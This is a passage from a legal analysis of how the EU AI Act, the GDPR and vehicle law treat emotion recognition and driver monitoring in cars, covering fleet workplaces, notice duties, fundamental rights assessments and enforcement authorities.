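It is less clear whether a carmaker can use Article 4a for the drowsiness warning. Article 2(2) lists the provisions that still apply to a car's safety components, and Article 4a is not among them. Read literally, the law would let a carmaker use data on ethnic origin to check its mood lights but not its drowsiness warning, which could save a life. If Article 2(2) removes only the high-risk duties, the carmaker can still use Article 4a. Otherwise it would probably need explicit consent from the people in its tests.

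### Documents and logs

The technical documentation under Article 11 of the AI Act describes the system's design, training data, tests, risk management and human oversight. The provider must prepare it before selling the system and keep it for ten years. The GDPR requires a much shorter record of each processing activity, covering its purpose, the types of data, the recipients and, where possible, the deletion dates. The two overlap on training data and security, so a carmaker can reuse some material, but it still needs both documents.

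A carmaker that buys the mood software from a supplier and sells the system under its own name is still the provider, and it needs information from the supplier to write the documentation. The amended Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This could ease the secrecy about training data that McStay and Urquhart encountered, at least between the two companies. The AI Omnibus also offers smaller companies a simplified documentation form, which could help a start-up but not a large carmaker.

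The laws conflict most directly over logs. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that the provider can trace faults and monitor the system. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The GDPR requires a controller to delete personal data once it no longer needs them, which for a mood label used to change the lights is within seconds.

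The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so it is debatable whether its general rule on storage counts as providing otherwise. A carmaker could argue that it needs the logs for six months because the AI Act requires them. A data protection authority would probably reply that this justifies keeping a log, but not including emotion data in it.

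Careful design can avoid most of the conflict. The log could record that version 3.4 of the model started at 14:02, found no face at 14:05 and stopped at 14:20. It does not need to record that the driver looked sad at 14:10. Leaving out the emotion labels also avoids a problem under Article 9 GDPR, because a six-month history of moods would probably be health data. However, engineers could not later check whether a particular label was right, so they would have to measure accuracy with volunteers instead.

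A company must keep only the logs it controls. In a private car, the log may stay in the vehicle, and the carmaker then needs a connection to read it and, under the ePrivacy Directive, normally the user's consent. The owner is not a deployer and has no duty to keep the log. The car must therefore be able to record events, but perhaps nobody has to keep the log.

### Human oversight and automated decisions

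Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. In a car, the only person available to do this is usually the driver, who also has to drive. Article 14 ties the oversight measures to the risk and the context, so an easy off switch and a ban on sudden changes of brightness would probably suffice for mood lighting.

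Article 22 GDPR protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone, including through profiling, if these have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A change from blue to amber light does neither. However, the consequences matter more than the form of the output. The EDPB accepts in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that even a platform's choice of what to show a user may be a "decision" if it can have serious consequences. Those guidelines concern the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but by the same reasoning, a robotaxi's decision to end a journey because it classified a passenger as aggressive might fall under Article 22.

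An emotion label can also count as an automated decision, depending on how it is used. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same rule could apply to mood data from a car if an insurer based premiums largely on it.

The AI Act's human oversight duty covers every high-risk system from the design stage. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only significant decisions and gives the person affected a right against the controller. For such decisions, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. The lighting needs an off switch under the oversight duty, but it makes no significant decision that would require an explanation.

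### Conformity assessment and registration

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own system against the AI Act's requirements, a procedure known as internal control. For biometric systems, including emotion recognition, Article 43(1) lets the carmaker choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place. Otherwise a notified body must examine the carmaker's quality management system and technical documentation.

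The harmonised standard of October 2026 on quality management covers how a company organises its work, but the choice under Article 43(1) between self-assessment and a notified body depends on standards for the system itself, such as those on data, logs and oversight. If these are not ready by December 2027, a carmaker will need a notified body for mood lighting that uses emotion recognition, while the provider of an AI system that sorts job applications can assess its own system.

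The notified body must also be qualified to assess this kind of system. The European Union assigns a code to each field in which notified bodies can work, and the code for emotion recognition is AIB 0203. Organisations that test vehicles for type approval cannot assess the lighting unless a national authority has designated them to do so. Cars cannot use the simpler route in Article 43(3), which is open only to products in Section A of Annex I.

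A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Retraining the mood model on new faces and sending it to cars as a software update could count as one, unless the carmaker planned the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. Carmakers that update their software every few weeks will have to decide which updates require a new assessment.

The GDPR has no equivalent. Certification under its Article 42 is voluntary, and a controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing only if its impact assessment shows that a high risk remains.

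After the assessment, the carmaker signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the system in the EU database. Under the GDPR, a company keeps its records of processing in its own files, and authorities can ask for them. The AI Act will therefore let drivers look up whether a car model reads faces for mood.

### An attempt at self-certification

Autischer and colleagues tried part of this process on the emotion software from an art installation, which gives some idea of what a carmaker could show. The installation was an easier case than a car because its camera filmed a person standing in front of a screen and its software distinguished only four states: anger, fear, calm and surprise.

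The first version of the model was right in 54 per cent of cases, about twice the rate of random guessing. But technical tests then found that its average confidence in its answers was about 27 per cent, when a model that gave all four states equal odds would score 25. It was barely distinguishing between the states, even when its top answer was correct.

The researchers then enlarged the model from about 1,700 adjustable values to more than 300,000, added a third collection of photographs, and simulated dim light, blur and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68 per cent, above their minimum of 60, and confidence to 79 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from the test data, since the earlier accuracy figure and this one are based on different sets of pictures. If the confidence figure covers all answers, the new model is also overconfident, because its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

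| Group | Accuracy of the improved model |
|---|---|
| Women | 70% |
| Men | 66% |
| White faces | Nearly 70% |
| Asian faces | 67% |
| African-American faces | 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues considered the differences by sex and race acceptable. They recorded the result for older people as a known limitation because they found no further training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. A carmaker could not make the same argument about its audience, since many people over 70 drive, and the researchers say that other uses would require a solution before certification.

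The pictures came without information on race, sex or age, so the researchers used other software to estimate it. The fairness results therefore compare estimated groups, and errors in the estimates affect the comparison. A developer who did this with identifiable faces would probably be processing special category data, because the Court of Justice does not require a sensitive inference to be correct. The AI Act bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race but exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets. This exemption and Article 4a together give a carmaker a plausible legal route to a similar test.

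The study did not show that the system complied with the AI Act. It did not examine data protection, transparency, security or human control. The researchers assessed their own work, and the Fraunhofer catalogue they used is not a harmonised standard. Doing the same would not entitle a carmaker to use internal control. But the technical tests found a serious weakness that the documents did not reveal, which is a good reason to require both.

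### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It does not apply to carmakers as providers or to rental companies.

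A city transport authority that ran cars with mood-based lighting would have to carry out the assessment. It is unclear whether a private robotaxi company under contract to the city would have to do the same. The AI Act's recitals list education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services, but do not mention transport.

The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, whom it affects, what harm it could cause them, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Much of this repeats the data protection impact assessment. Under the amended Article 27(4), the deployer may refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them, and the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, must provide a questionnaire that allows for this.

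In mid-2026, *A view from Brussels* (Roccia) reported the view of Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, that anyone who needs the fundamental rights assessment will most likely need the data protection assessment too, but the reverse is not necessarily true. The taxi company in the earlier example, for instance, would normally carry out only the data protection assessment.

### Telling people that a system is reading their mood

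Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required deployers of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. The only exception is for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that the duty also covers later analysis of stored recordings. A taxi company that ran stored cabin video through mood software to measure customer satisfaction would have to tell its passengers. The law prescribes no particular form, so a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement can be enough. The information must be clear and distinguishable, and people must receive it no later than their first exposure to the system.

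The GDPR requires notice when the controller obtains the data, so the timing is almost the same as under the AI Act. A GDPR notice must contain more, including who the controller is, why and on what legal basis it processes the data, and how long it keeps the data. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says a company can often combine the two notices, but that informing people does not make the use lawful. A sentence deep inside a privacy policy would hardly count as the distinguishable notice the AI Act requires. In the example car, an icon that lights up while the software reads faces, with the full information one tap away, would meet the notice duties under both laws.

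The European Commission's code of practice on transparency does not cover Article 50(3), as Faegre Drinker points out, so the main source of further guidance for deployers is the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). According to the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November, the Commission had posted nearly all the translations.

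### Who has to tell the people in the car

The duty to inform applies to whoever has authority over the system, even without technical control of it. The European Commission explains authority as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used.

A car owner who switches on the lighting for private use is not a deployer. If the software runs only in the car, the carmaker does not decide when to use it, so the carmaker is not a deployer either. Probably nobody has to tell a friend in the passenger seat that the car is reading her face. This changes if the carmaker collects the mood data for its own purposes, since the European Commission accepts that one company can be both provider and deployer. A self-employed taxi driver who uses the lighting for customers is also a deployer.

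The GDPR fills this gap only in part. The Slovenian communications regulator AKOS points out that people without a duty to inform under the AI Act may still have one under data protection law. But the GDPR also exempts purely personal use, and it binds the carmaker only if the carmaker is a controller. From December 2027 the carmaker's risk management could help, because it is foreseeable that a passenger may not know about the system. A visible icon is a cheap remedy that does not depend on who the deployer is.

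A rental company chooses its cars and can have the lighting switched off before handing over the key, but the customer decides whether to use the lighting on the road. The Commission's definition of a deployer mentions both decisions but does not explain what happens when different people make them. The Commission does say that a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A rental company could claim to be in the same position because it only set out to obtain a car.

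That comparison is weak if the lighting is on by default, because the company decides that every customer will be exposed to it. The better reading is that such a company is a deployer. If the customer has to switch the lighting on, the company's responsibility is doubtful, and a customer on holiday is exempt. On a business trip, the customer's employer may be the deployer. With a long private lease, the leasing company has little say in how the car is used, so the customer is in much the same position as an owner. Rental companies can avoid the question by switching the function off. If they leave it on, a clause in the rental contract is not enough for passengers who never saw it.

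The operator of a driverless taxi is clearly a deployer, because it chooses to use the lighting, decides how to use it, and does so for profit. Staff who supervise the cars remotely are not separate deployers, because the European Commission attributes their actions to the company. If the operator also built the mood software and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. An app that only passes on bookings is neither a provider nor a deployer.

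The operator must inform everyone in the car before the camera starts reading their faces. A message in the booking app reaches only the person who ordered the taxi, so the operator also needs a sign at the door or on a screen, and an announcement for blind passengers. An operator based outside the EU has the same duty if it foresees that the system's output will be used in the EU, so a Swiss company that regularly takes passengers to a German airport would be covered.

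### The joint guidelines that have not arrived

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* page describes the work as a project with the AI Office.

The guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact have been delayed several times. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported that the head of the EDPS expected them in early 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, quoted a Commission official who planned to publish a draft for consultation in the coming months, without waiting for the legislators. By the middle of the year, Roccia thought a draft could come soon and the final text by the end of 2026. No draft seems to have appeared by early December.

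The EDPB adopted another set of draft guidelines, on the Digital Services Act, in September 2025 and the final version a year later. At that pace, even a draft published in January 2027 would not become final until after the duties for emotion recognition begin.

The planned content of the guidelines is clearer than their date. Roccia reports that Pažereckaitė said they would cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They may let companies put both impact assessments in one document. They would also treat transparency under the AI Act as helping to meet the GDPR's accountability duties. At the same conference, Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, said of the new rules on bias testing that "the balance isn't quite right yet".

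For cars, the most useful additions would be a rule on what a log may leave out and clarification of who must inform the passengers of a private or rented car. Pažereckaitė named neither topic, though both could come up under accountability and transparency. Until these points are settled, a carmaker can reduce its legal risk under both laws by keeping mood labels out of the logs and showing an icon whenever the software is reading a face.

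## People who drive for a living

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. A worker's consent does not lift the ban. Lighting that adapts to the driver's mood is therefore probably illegal in a parcel van, even if its maker meets every duty the Act sets for high-risk systems, although a private owner may use it.

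The ban applies to both suppliers and employers, because it covers selling a system, putting it into service for this purpose, and using it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a text of the Act that marks every change, shows that the AI Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5 but left this one unchanged.

### Which vehicles count as workplaces

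In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission describes a workplace as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation. Its examples include cars and mobile work sites, so a lorry cab, a bus driver's seat and a taxi qualify. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees, so a haulier may not use software to measure how nervous a candidate is during a test drive.

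Self-employed drivers are harder to classify. The Commission includes them when they work for an organisation, so a ride-hailing company is not allowed to read the emotions of a driver who owns the car. A taxi owner who works alone and turns on mood-based lighting for her own pleasure also uses emotion recognition at work. But the legislators justified the ban by the imbalance of power between employers and workers, and she has no employer, so an authority that followed this reasoning would probably not pursue her.

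The ban does not protect customers. The European Commission allows a call centre to detect anger in its customers' voices, and a supermarket to watch for suspicious shoppers if it does not track its staff. A taxi company may therefore use software to read its passengers' moods, subject to the duties on emotion recognition, but not the driver's. The Commission accepts that some systems aimed at the public will also pick up staff, such as security guards at a stadium. A taxi company could hardly argue that this is unavoidable, because it knows where the driver sits and can exclude that seat from the analysis.

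The ban does not cover fatigue detection, but it might cover a fleet system that scored drivers' attentiveness from their facial expressions. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* page lists software that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of a banned system.

### What the safety exception requires

The European Commission wants authorities to read the exception narrowly, and sets several conditions:

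- **Purpose.** The system must protect life or health. An employer may not use the exception to prevent theft or fraud, so a haulier cannot scan drivers' faces for signs that they plan to steal the cargo.
- **Necessity.** The employer must show an explicit need, judged objectively and not by what would suit the business. It also has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work.
- **Proportion.** The employer must limit how long it uses the system, on whom and on what scale.
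- **Safeguards.** The Commission suggests a written expert opinion on the particular use, obtained in advance.
- **No reuse.** The employer may not use the data for anything else, including judging the worker's performance.

The Commission accepts that an employer may measure stress or concentration where a lapse would create a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines. Driving a 40-tonne lorry seems comparable, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a labour-law analysis from March 2025, suggests that the exception could cover transport. It adds that the employer would still have to pass the necessity test, and that protecting workers is often hard to distinguish from monitoring their productivity.

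A lorry that checks whether the driver is panicking before it hands back control has a good chance of meeting these conditions, because the check lasts a moment, serves one purpose and need not leave a record. A system that monitors a bus driver for anger throughout a shift is harder to defend, since a speed limiter or better timetables might prevent more accidents with less intrusion. If the software often mistakes concentration for anger, the employer will also struggle to show that it needs the system for safety.

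### The courier's stress score

The daily stress score very likely counts as emotion recognition, although Wolters Kluwer notes that the Act itself does not classify stress.

The parcel company's best defence is safety, since stressed couriers may crash more often and a manager who knew about the strain could shorten their routes. But the stress score arrives after the round, too late to warn anyone during it. The company also already knows how many parcels each courier carries, how late the rounds end and who misses breaks, so it can shorten the routes without analysing anyone's face. Because the score covers every courier on every working day, it is the general stress monitoring that the Commission excludes from the exception.

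The company therefore breaks the ban even if the manager never acts on the score. Changes to the design lead to different results:

| Version of the function | Does the workplace ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The van warns the courier of dangerous stress and stores nothing | Perhaps not, if the employer can prove the need |
| The manager receives a daily score | Yes |
| The manager sees only a team average | Yes, because the software first scores each courier |
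| The score affects pay or shifts | Yes, and the safety defence fails |
| The company keeps the scores but nobody reads them | Yes, because the software has already inferred the emotion |
| The courier uses the score for training and nobody else sees it | Probably not |
| The manager receives a drowsiness figure instead | No |

The training row follows the European Commission's call-centre example, in which staff may use emotion recognition to train themselves if the results do not reach human resources and do not affect their jobs. Likewise, a transport company could let bus drivers use it to practise staying calm with angry passengers.

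Even an employer that met the safety exception would find a long history of stress scores hard to justify as strictly necessary.

The mood-based lighting has no safety purpose, so the parcel company should have it disabled in its vans. A van maker that sells the function mainly to fleets also risks breaching the ban. For an ordinary car, the employer is more clearly responsible, because private buyers may lawfully use the same function.

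Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers more than the Act does, and allow collective agreements that do the same. A country could therefore remove the safety exception for drivers.

### Monitoring that is lawful but high-risk

Many systems that monitor drivers do not infer emotions, so the ban does not apply to them. Some of these are high-risk under point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers AI intended to make decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour. The duties start in December 2027, as they do for emotion recognition.

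In its 2026 draft guidelines, the European Commission says that systematic monitoring or evaluation of workers is enough to make a system high-risk, even if it has no effect on pay or hours. According to a footnote, software that measures fatigue or heart rate may be high-risk if the employer uses the measurements to judge performance, but not if it uses them purely for medical or safety reasons.

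If a haulier adds a fatigue camera to its lorries and the alarm sounds only in the cab, point 4(b) does not apply. The same is probably true if control room staff receive the alarm and phone the driver to suggest a stop. But if the haulier ranks its drivers each month by their number of alarms, the system is high-risk. The Commission's safety exclusion covers only systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for medical, safety or asset protection reasons, so even one bonus scheme based on the alarms could take the system outside the exclusion.

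The draft also classifies a system as high-risk if a ride-hailing platform uses it to lower drivers' pay because of poor ratings or slow trips. A food delivery app that suggests busy areas is not high-risk under the draft, provided that couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act will require employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but not to obtain their agreement. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour lawyers Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that workers who hear of a system shortly before installation have no real influence over it. They want collective bargaining to cover both the decision to introduce a system and its design.

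### Why a driver's consent rarely counts

The GDPR already applies to all these systems, and many employers' first idea is to ask drivers to sign a consent form. But consent under the GDPR must be freely given, and a courier who depends on the job cannot easily refuse. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent describe it as unlikely that employees could respond freely to an employer's request to switch on camera monitoring.

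Drivers can consent if refusing does not disadvantage them. German law, for example, accepts that consent may be freely given if the worker gains an advantage or shares the employer's interest. A courier could probably consent to a face login that only adjusts the seat, if using a key instead works just as well.

According to a footnote in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, emotion recognition under the safety exception will also require consent under data protection law. Read literally, this would make the exception almost useless, because employers can seldom obtain valid consent. The footnote is not binding, and it is better read as requiring a valid legal basis, which will usually be something other than consent.

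An employer's lawful basis for using a fatigue camera could be its legitimate interests or a legal duty to protect staff. If the camera produces health data, Article 9(2)(b) GDPR offers an exception for duties under employment law. The exception applies only if EU or national law, or a collective agreement under national law, authorises the processing and provides safeguards for the workers.

### National employment rules and works councils

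Article 88 GDPR allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, and Article 88 expressly mentions workplace monitoring systems. Rules on cameras that monitor drivers can therefore differ between member states.

The Court of Justice has limited this freedom in two German cases. In 2023, in a dispute over livestreamed school lessons in Hesse, it held that a national rule is not "more specific" if it merely repeats the GDPR's general conditions. In December 2024, in *K GmbH*, it held that an agreement between an employer and a works council must also meet the GDPR's other requirements, and that courts must be able to review it fully. A works agreement can therefore regulate the use of a fatigue camera but cannot make unnecessary processing lawful.

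In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A camera that sends clips to the office needs agreement, but a warning that never leaves the cab normally should not, because it gives the employer nothing to evaluate.

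Italian law similarly requires an employer to have an agreement with workers' representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate for any equipment that can monitor workers remotely.

### Drivers who work through an app

Ride-hailing drivers and many food couriers have additional protection under the Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban, this rule has no safety exception and does not depend on biometric data, so it also bars a platform from inferring a driver's irritation from text messages.

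The directive also forbids platforms to identify workers by comparing their biometric data with a database of many people, but platforms may still check a selfie against the account holder's own photograph. These rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. But a parcel company with its own vans and fixed rounds is probably not a platform, so the courier in the example car could have less protection than someone who delivers meals through an app. Aloisi and De Stefano see this as a general gap, since none of the directive, the AI Act and the GDPR covers every algorithmic tool in conventional employment.

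### What authorities and courts have decided

Few of the well-known European decisions on professional drivers concern the vehicle cabin, and none of the decisions below involved software that estimates a driver's alertness or mood from the face.

In 2020 the Finnish data protection authority's sanctions board fined Taksi Helsinki €72,000. The company had recorded images and sound in its taxis without properly assessing the risks beforehand. The case was mainly about that failure, so it gives little guidance on when a company may film its drivers.

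The closest guidance is an example in a 2017 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party. A transport company installs cab cameras that save video and sound after sudden braking or swerving, to improve driving skills. The Working Party concluded that the drivers' rights outweigh the company's interest. It pointed to less intrusive measures, such as blocking phone use and fitting emergency braking or lane departure warnings. The opinion is not binding and predates the compulsory warnings, but a fleet operator that wants to store cabin footage will have to address its reasoning.

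**Identity checks.** In November 2024 the Italian data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery platform Glovo, €5 million for several breaches of its riders' rights and barred it from continuing to check their identity by facial recognition. In Britain, the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang brought a discrimination claim against Uber Eats after its face checks repeatedly failed to recognise him and he lost access to the app. He received a settlement in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the software was biased. Both cases concerned phone apps, but a fleet that used face login in its vehicles to decide who may drive would raise similar issues.

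**Location and driving style.** The Italian authority also fined a haulage company €50,000 in 2025 for continuously tracking about 50 drivers by satellite in ways the labour inspectorate had not authorised. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, was more lenient in a 2022 case from Portugal, finding no violation when an employer dismissed a medical sales representative based on distances recorded by a tracker in his company car.

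In 2016, before the GDPR applied, the German Federal Labour Court considered the case of a bus driver who refused to use a system that recorded hard braking, speeding and similar events. It held that a works agreement could oblige him to use it. The system showed the driver warning lights and reported on his driving to the company, but it did not film him.

**Automated decisions.** In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. The court found that human involvement in several of the decisions was little more than symbolic and treated those decisions as automated under Article 22 GDPR. A fleet operator whose software cuts drivers' shifts after a certain number of fatigue alarms could face the same finding.

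**Emotions.** The Hungarian data protection authority has ruled on emotion analysis of bank staff, though no case on this list concerned a driver's emotions. Budapest Bank used AI to analyse the voices of customers and employees on recorded calls. In 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. The parcel company's stress score would have been open to challenge under the GDPR even without the AI Act's ban.

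Rhein-Zeitung's *Datenschützer geben Entwarnung bei Kameras im Auto* (2026) reports that, according to German data protection officials, the new cabin cameras do not in general break data protection law. Their statement covers the systems fitted to new cars, not what an employer may do with data from its own camera.

### Safety or surveillance

Many fleets treat cabin cameras as a standard part of their safety programmes, according to *It's about safety, not a peep show*, a column for American truckers (Klepper, 2026). Scirica (2026), in *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, agrees that the technology protects fleets but warns of legal exposure under state laws on wiretapping, biometrics and notice, which differ. Insurers also have an interest, because footage can show who caused a crash and fewer crashes mean fewer claims.

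Operators have some evidence that involving the employer helps. In the heavy-vehicle trial that Fitzharris and colleagues summarise, fatigue events fell further when the employer also received feedback in real time. This is a good argument for telling a dispatcher at once that a driver is falling asleep, but it does not show that a manager needs a monthly ranking of drivers.

Unions fear that employers will use safety data to speed up work and discipline people. In 2022 the European Trade Union Confederation called for an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. The European Commission has also noted that continuous monitoring through wearable devices may itself increase stress. Aloisi and De Stefano note that an employer can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German companies, in which consultation with workers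 improved job quality without losing the productivity gains.

The two sides mainly disagree about who should see the data and what the employer may do with them. A works agreement could settle much of this by letting dispatchers see confirmed emergencies, giving managers only anonymous totals and ruling out discipline based on the data. Hauliers would lose little safety, since a dispatcher could still stop a driver who is falling asleep. Insurers would lose more, because anonymous totals cannot show how one driver behaved before a crash.

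The next dispute may be about brain signals. Wolters Kluwer describes a headband that detects microsleep from brain waves and sounds an alert. This is not emotion recognition as long as the headband measures only fatigue. The Commission's planned Quality Jobs Act could restrict such devices. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 9 December, in *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work*, that leaked drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their abilities or monitor their cognitive state.

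One draft would let member states permit the processing for specific purposes, such as tracking stress, focus and fatigue in high-risk settings. Lorry driving would be an obvious candidate. The Commission was due to present the proposal on 15 December, and the text could change before then. If the exemption stays in the text, national governments will decide whether a haulier may ask its drivers to wear the headband.

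## Who enforces the rules and from when

The AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, but Germany had no enforcement authority for the ban until the end of July 2026. The GDPR and the type-approval rules already had their own authorities. A complaint about the example car can therefore involve three kinds of authority, each with different powers.

### What each authority can do

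**Type-approval authorities** decide whether a vehicle model may go on sale, and an approval from one member state counts in all the others. They can refuse an approval or withdraw it later. The type-approval framework, Regulation (EU) 2018/858, also requires each country to have a market surveillance authority that tests vehicles already on sale. It must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year. A country that registers three million vehicles has to test only 75, and these tests cover emissions and crash safety as well as cabin warnings. If a model breaks the rules, the authority can order the carmaker to repair or recall it, and the Commission can order measures across the EU.

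**Market surveillance authorities under the AI Act** check AI systems on the market and in use. They can demand documents, inspect business premises without warning, buy a product anonymously and take it apart, and order a company to withdraw it. For high-risk systems they can also demand the training data and, as a last resort, the source code.

**Data protection authorities** supervise the companies that process personal data. They can demand any information they need, order a company to stop processing data or delete it, and impose fines. They cannot recall a car, and they have little power over a software supplier that never handles drivers' data.

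### Germany's authorities

In Germany the Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), the federal motor transport authority, approves vehicles and monitors vehicles on sale. The data protection authorities of the federal states supervise most private companies. The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy networks, became the main AI Act authority on 29 July 2026. Its tasks include overseeing the rules on prohibited practices, transparency and certain AI systems for managing workers (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

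Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) makes the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for every AI system that the law does not assign to another authority. Authorities that already supervise the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, also apply the AI Act to them. The law's sections on responsibilities do not mention the KBA, so the Bundesnetzagentur supervises the mood-based lighting in a car, although the KBA approved the car itself.

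Finland has less of a divide. Its transport and communications agency, Traficom, approves vehicles and is also one of the country's AI Act authorities.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the notified bodies, but many were late. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks these appointments, counted nine states with both on 17 June 2026. Another twelve had made partial progress, and six had appointed neither. Germany was among the twelve, so its new law brings the number with both to at least ten. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page warns that late states may face infringement proceedings.

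The law firm CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a much higher figure. That figure probably includes the many existing product-safety offices that would supervise AI in their own sectors, whereas the institute looks at whether each country has completed its appointments.

The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some AI systems, including those built on a general-purpose model made by the same company as the system. This rule excludes systems "related to products" covered by Annex I. A voice assistant built into a car should therefore remain under the national authority's supervision, even if the same company made the assistant and the underlying model.

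### A courier's complaint in Germany

Suppose the courier in the example car works in Germany and learns that her manager receives a daily stress score. She can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur, the central complaints office for the AI Act. The agency can ask the parcel company for its contract with the supplier, examine the software, order the company to stop using the software and impose a fine. It can also act against the supplier for selling a banned system.

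The Bundesnetzagentur must also pass her complaint to the data protection authority, because the score involves personal data. That authority can demand the company's impact assessment and ask for the company's legal basis for processing the data. German law requires the two authorities to tell each other about planned measures. They may exchange trade secrets and personal data where strictly necessary.

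The KBA has a role if the stress score uses drowsiness values from the compulsory warning system, because this would breach the closed-loop rule in vehicle law. The Bundesnetzagentur is only required to forward complaints to other AI Act authorities and to bodies that protect fundamental rights, and the KBA is neither. The German law does require it to cooperate with other authorities affected by a case, so it may well inform the KBA, but the courier would be safer writing to the KBA herself. If another country approved the van, the KBA can take measures in Germany, but only the authority that granted the approval can withdraw it.

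In March 2026, the German consumer federation vzbv asked for an accessible and user-friendly complaints system, among other changes to the draft of this law (Blinn 2026). The final text requires such a system. The federation also wanted people to be able to keep using the same portal after the Bundesnetzagentur had passed their complaint to another authority, but the law only requires the Bundesnetzagentur to tell them which market surveillance authority now has the case.

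### Access to documents under Article 77

Article 77 of the AI Act helps bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection authorities and equality bodies, obtain evidence. All 27 member states had named these bodies by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Germany has 20 of them, while Latvia has only its ombudsman.

Springlex's *Article 77 Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) reproduces the original wording. It let these bodies request documentation created under the Act, but only about the high-risk uses in Annex III. The AI Omnibus made three main changes:

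- The right now covers "information" as well as documentation, and the limit to Annex III has gone.
- A body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer if necessary.
- The authorities on both sides must cooperate and help each other.

The new route is slower if the market surveillance authority is understaffed. However, recital 36 of the AI Omnibus preserves any power to ask a company directly, so a data protection authority can still use the GDPR to question the parcel company. Article 77 is most useful to it when it needs documents from a software supplier that processes no personal data.

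The right to request documentation under Article 77 may produce little before December 2027, when providers of emotion recognition systems must start keeping technical records. A banned stress score may never have any, because the duty to keep them applies to high-risk systems and not to prohibited ones. The right probably does not cover the drowsiness warning, since Article 77 is not among the provisions that Article 2(2) applies to vehicles' safety components.

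### A fault that no authority can correct

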